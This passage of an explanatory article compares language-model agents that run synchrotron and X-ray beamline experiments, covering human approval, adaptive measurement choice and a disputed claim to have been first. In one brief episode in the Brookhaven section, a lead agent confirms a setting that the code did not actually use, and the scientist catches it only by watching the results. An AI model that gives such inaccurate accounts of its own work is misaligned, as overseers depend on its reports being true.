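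Argonne's agents used language models to do multi-stage work on a real instrument at a production synchrotron. The journal version of the paper appeared in 2026. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry, *CALMS*, describes the system as semi-autonomous because it requests human approval before it runs anything. The ALS also requires approval for writes, so that requirement can't justify excluding Argonne's system from the claim to be first while counting Berkeley's.

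The Argonne work still differs from the ALS work in two ways. Its agents measured a sample rather than the accelerator, which supports the ALS claim to be first only if "synchrotron" means the ring. They also followed a shorter procedure than the ALS measurement, finding a particle and scanning it. Whether that supports the claim depends on how many stages make an experiment "multi-stage", which nobody has defined.

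Chen and colleagues built what they call an AI X-ray scientist and tried it at SLAC's synchrotron in California. Its task was to align a single crystal, which scatters X-rays into sharp spots only at certain orientations. A scientist must work out how the crystal sits on its mount before taking useful data, which can take up a good part of a visit.

The system sent commands to the diffractometer (the instrument that turns the crystal and the detector), analysed the scattering pattern and made adjustments until it had worked out the crystal's orientation. When a motor behaved unexpectedly, the system detected the problem, changed its approach and allowed for the problem in later steps, according to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026). It used an off-the-shelf language model. The university gives no figures for the system's precision or success rate.

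How much of the test was real is also slightly unclear. Northeastern University describes it as the steps of "a simulated experiment" in an actual X-ray facility, while TMI, the materials institute at the University of Texas where Zhantao Chen works, says the system corrected alignment problems on an operational synchrotron. The test was probably a rehearsal on real equipment.

The paper appeared in the July 2026 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but Chan and colleagues cite a version from 2025, the year of the ALS measurement. The AI X-ray scientist had more freedom than the Accelerator Assistant because a person gave it broad guidance and it chose each step. But alignment only prepares for an experiment, and the system didn't interact with the storage ring.

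### Who chooses the next measurement

The ALS scan followed a list of points fixed in advance, so the beam size readings did not affect where the devices moved next. At Beamline 5.3.1, the agent can propose a scan, but the user confirms it. Researchers elsewhere have since let software choose the next measurement based on the last one.

An Argonne agent did this in a trial first reported on 5 October 2026. Researchers asked it in plain language to find the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) explains how it worked:

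1. The X-ray microscope recorded scattering patterns at overlapping positions on the chip.
2. An Argonne model called PtychoFM turned the patterns into an image while the measurement was still running.
3. Meta's Segment Anything Model 3, which separates an image into distinct objects or areas, marked the main features.
4. The agent used the result to decide where to scan next, and repeated the process as it closed in on the boundary.

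The agent can make routine adjustments alone and asks for a person when the risk or uncertainty is higher. This could save a lot of time when the feature is tiny, because visiting scientists often spend much of their beam time looking for it. However, MoveTheNeedle.news notes that Argonne's account doesn't compare the agent with an experienced operator or give its success rate on different chips. A simple search pattern might have found this boundary just as quickly.

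The trial is part of SYNAPS-I, a project the ALS leads, so Berkeley Lab is a partner in this work as well as a competitor. In another SYNAPS-I test, at Brookhaven, software surveyed a large sample, picked out interesting regions and took high-resolution images of them "without human intervention", according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026). Brookhaven credits machine learning and doesn't mention a language model choosing the regions.

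#### A Gaussian process instead of a language model

The successor to VISION splits the choice among a person, language models and a statistical program. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports three sessions using it at a Brookhaven beamline, with more than 50 active hours in total. In all three, the researchers mapped a film of tiny rods, some lying flat in layers and others standing upright in a hexagonal pattern. In one, they also measured a second material.

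A scientist told the lead agent, built on Claude Code, what to look for. Other agents ran the beamline, analysed the scattering and set up a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the signal at unmeasured positions and how uncertain each estimate is. A scoring rule then picked the next position to measure. The language models wrote and adjusted the code around this loop, but they didn't choose the individual positions.

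The scientist could change the aim during a session. In one case, the system switched from looking for the strongest signal to looking for the edge of a region, and took the first measurement under the new rule 21 minutes after the request. The median for 23 such changes was 22 minutes. Luthra and colleagues say that complex changes could previously wait months for the next visit. Setting up a basic autonomous experiment at the beamline used to take about six hours. With the agents, it took one scientist about two hours, and the team estimates it would take one hour now that the connection to the beamline exists.

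Some mistakes were caught only because the scientist was watching the results. The lead agent had confirmed a minimum step of 0.01 millimetres, but the scientist noticed that the measured points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. Another agent then found and fixed the error in the code. In the same session, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the upright rods instead of the flat ones. Motor limits would not have caught either fault, because every position was safe.

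Luthra and colleagues also analysed the complete message records to see who made each decision. The scientist made about a third of the decisions (31–38%, depending on the session) and the lead agent more than half (53–58%). The scientist made just over half of the decisions about ideas that another participant had proposed. These shares are approximate, because a Claude model did most of the labelling and the data come from one scientist at one beamline. They describe autonomy more fully than a single label does, and the ALS has published nothing similar for its control room.

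#### When more freedom helps

The table compares the systems by how they choose measurements.

| System | Who or what picks the next measurement | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| ALS storage ring, 2025 | A fixed list of points from the operator's request | Designs the scan and approves the script |
| ALS Beamline 5.3.1, 2026 | The agent proposes a scan | Confirms or changes it |
| Argonne nanoprobe, 2025 | An agent picks a particle from an image | Approves the action |
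| AI X-ray scientist at SLAC | The agent picks its next adjustment from the scattering pattern | Gives broad guidance |
| Argonne chip trial, 2026 | The agent, from live images | Sets the task and helps when asked |
| Brookhaven rod films, 2026 | A Gaussian process | Sets and changes the aim |

The ALS control-room system has the least freedom of the six, but more freedom would not have improved its measurement. A test for hysteresis needs a fixed order, and a program that chose each gap adaptively would have spoiled the comparison. Adaptive choice is more useful for a search, where most of the sample is irrelevant and nobody knows in advance where the interesting part is.

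A bad choice also has worse consequences on the ring than at a beamline. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise for laboratory experiments in general, in which the researcher and the agent agree on goals and limits before the agent varies the settings within a safe range. The ALS could allow this for small, well-understood changes, if the limits in its database are reliable.

### How strong the claim is

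The claim to be first is well supported as worded in the paper's conclusion. GAIA ran on a research accelerator, the Kaiser study covered one tuning task, and VISION and the Argonne nanoprobe agents worked at beamlines. None of them carried out a multi-stage experiment on the storage ring of a production synchrotron. The distinction matters because a mistake on the ring can have much more serious consequences.

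The news report's version is harder to defend, because a reader could easily take an experiment "at a production synchrotron" to include the work at the Argonne nanoprobe, which became public slightly earlier. But Berkeley's August 2025 preprint on its framework already described a deployment at the ALS, so the order of publication doesn't clearly favour either laboratory. The two groups were working at about the same time, and a gap of a few weeks between preprints is little evidence of whose agents ran first. The introduction's version, which covers any multi-agent system in a production synchrotron, is the hardest to defend because of VISION.

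Researchers who have since reviewed the field neither dispute nor repeat the claim. Luthra and colleagues list Osprey as a framework for multistage accelerator experiments, alongside the Argonne agents, the crystal-alignment system and a newer beamline platform called Lightfall. Two of them work at Berkeley Lab, so their assessment isn't fully independent. Chan and colleagues, at the ALS, credit other groups with agents that operate directly on real instruments. They claim only that no earlier system had combined portability, safe execution and user oversight in a framework for general beamline use.

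Their silence about who was first is weak support for the ALS claim, because scientists rarely argue about priority in papers. Another group would have to show that its language-model agent ran a multi-stage experiment on a working storage ring before the ALS did to overturn the narrow version of the claim.
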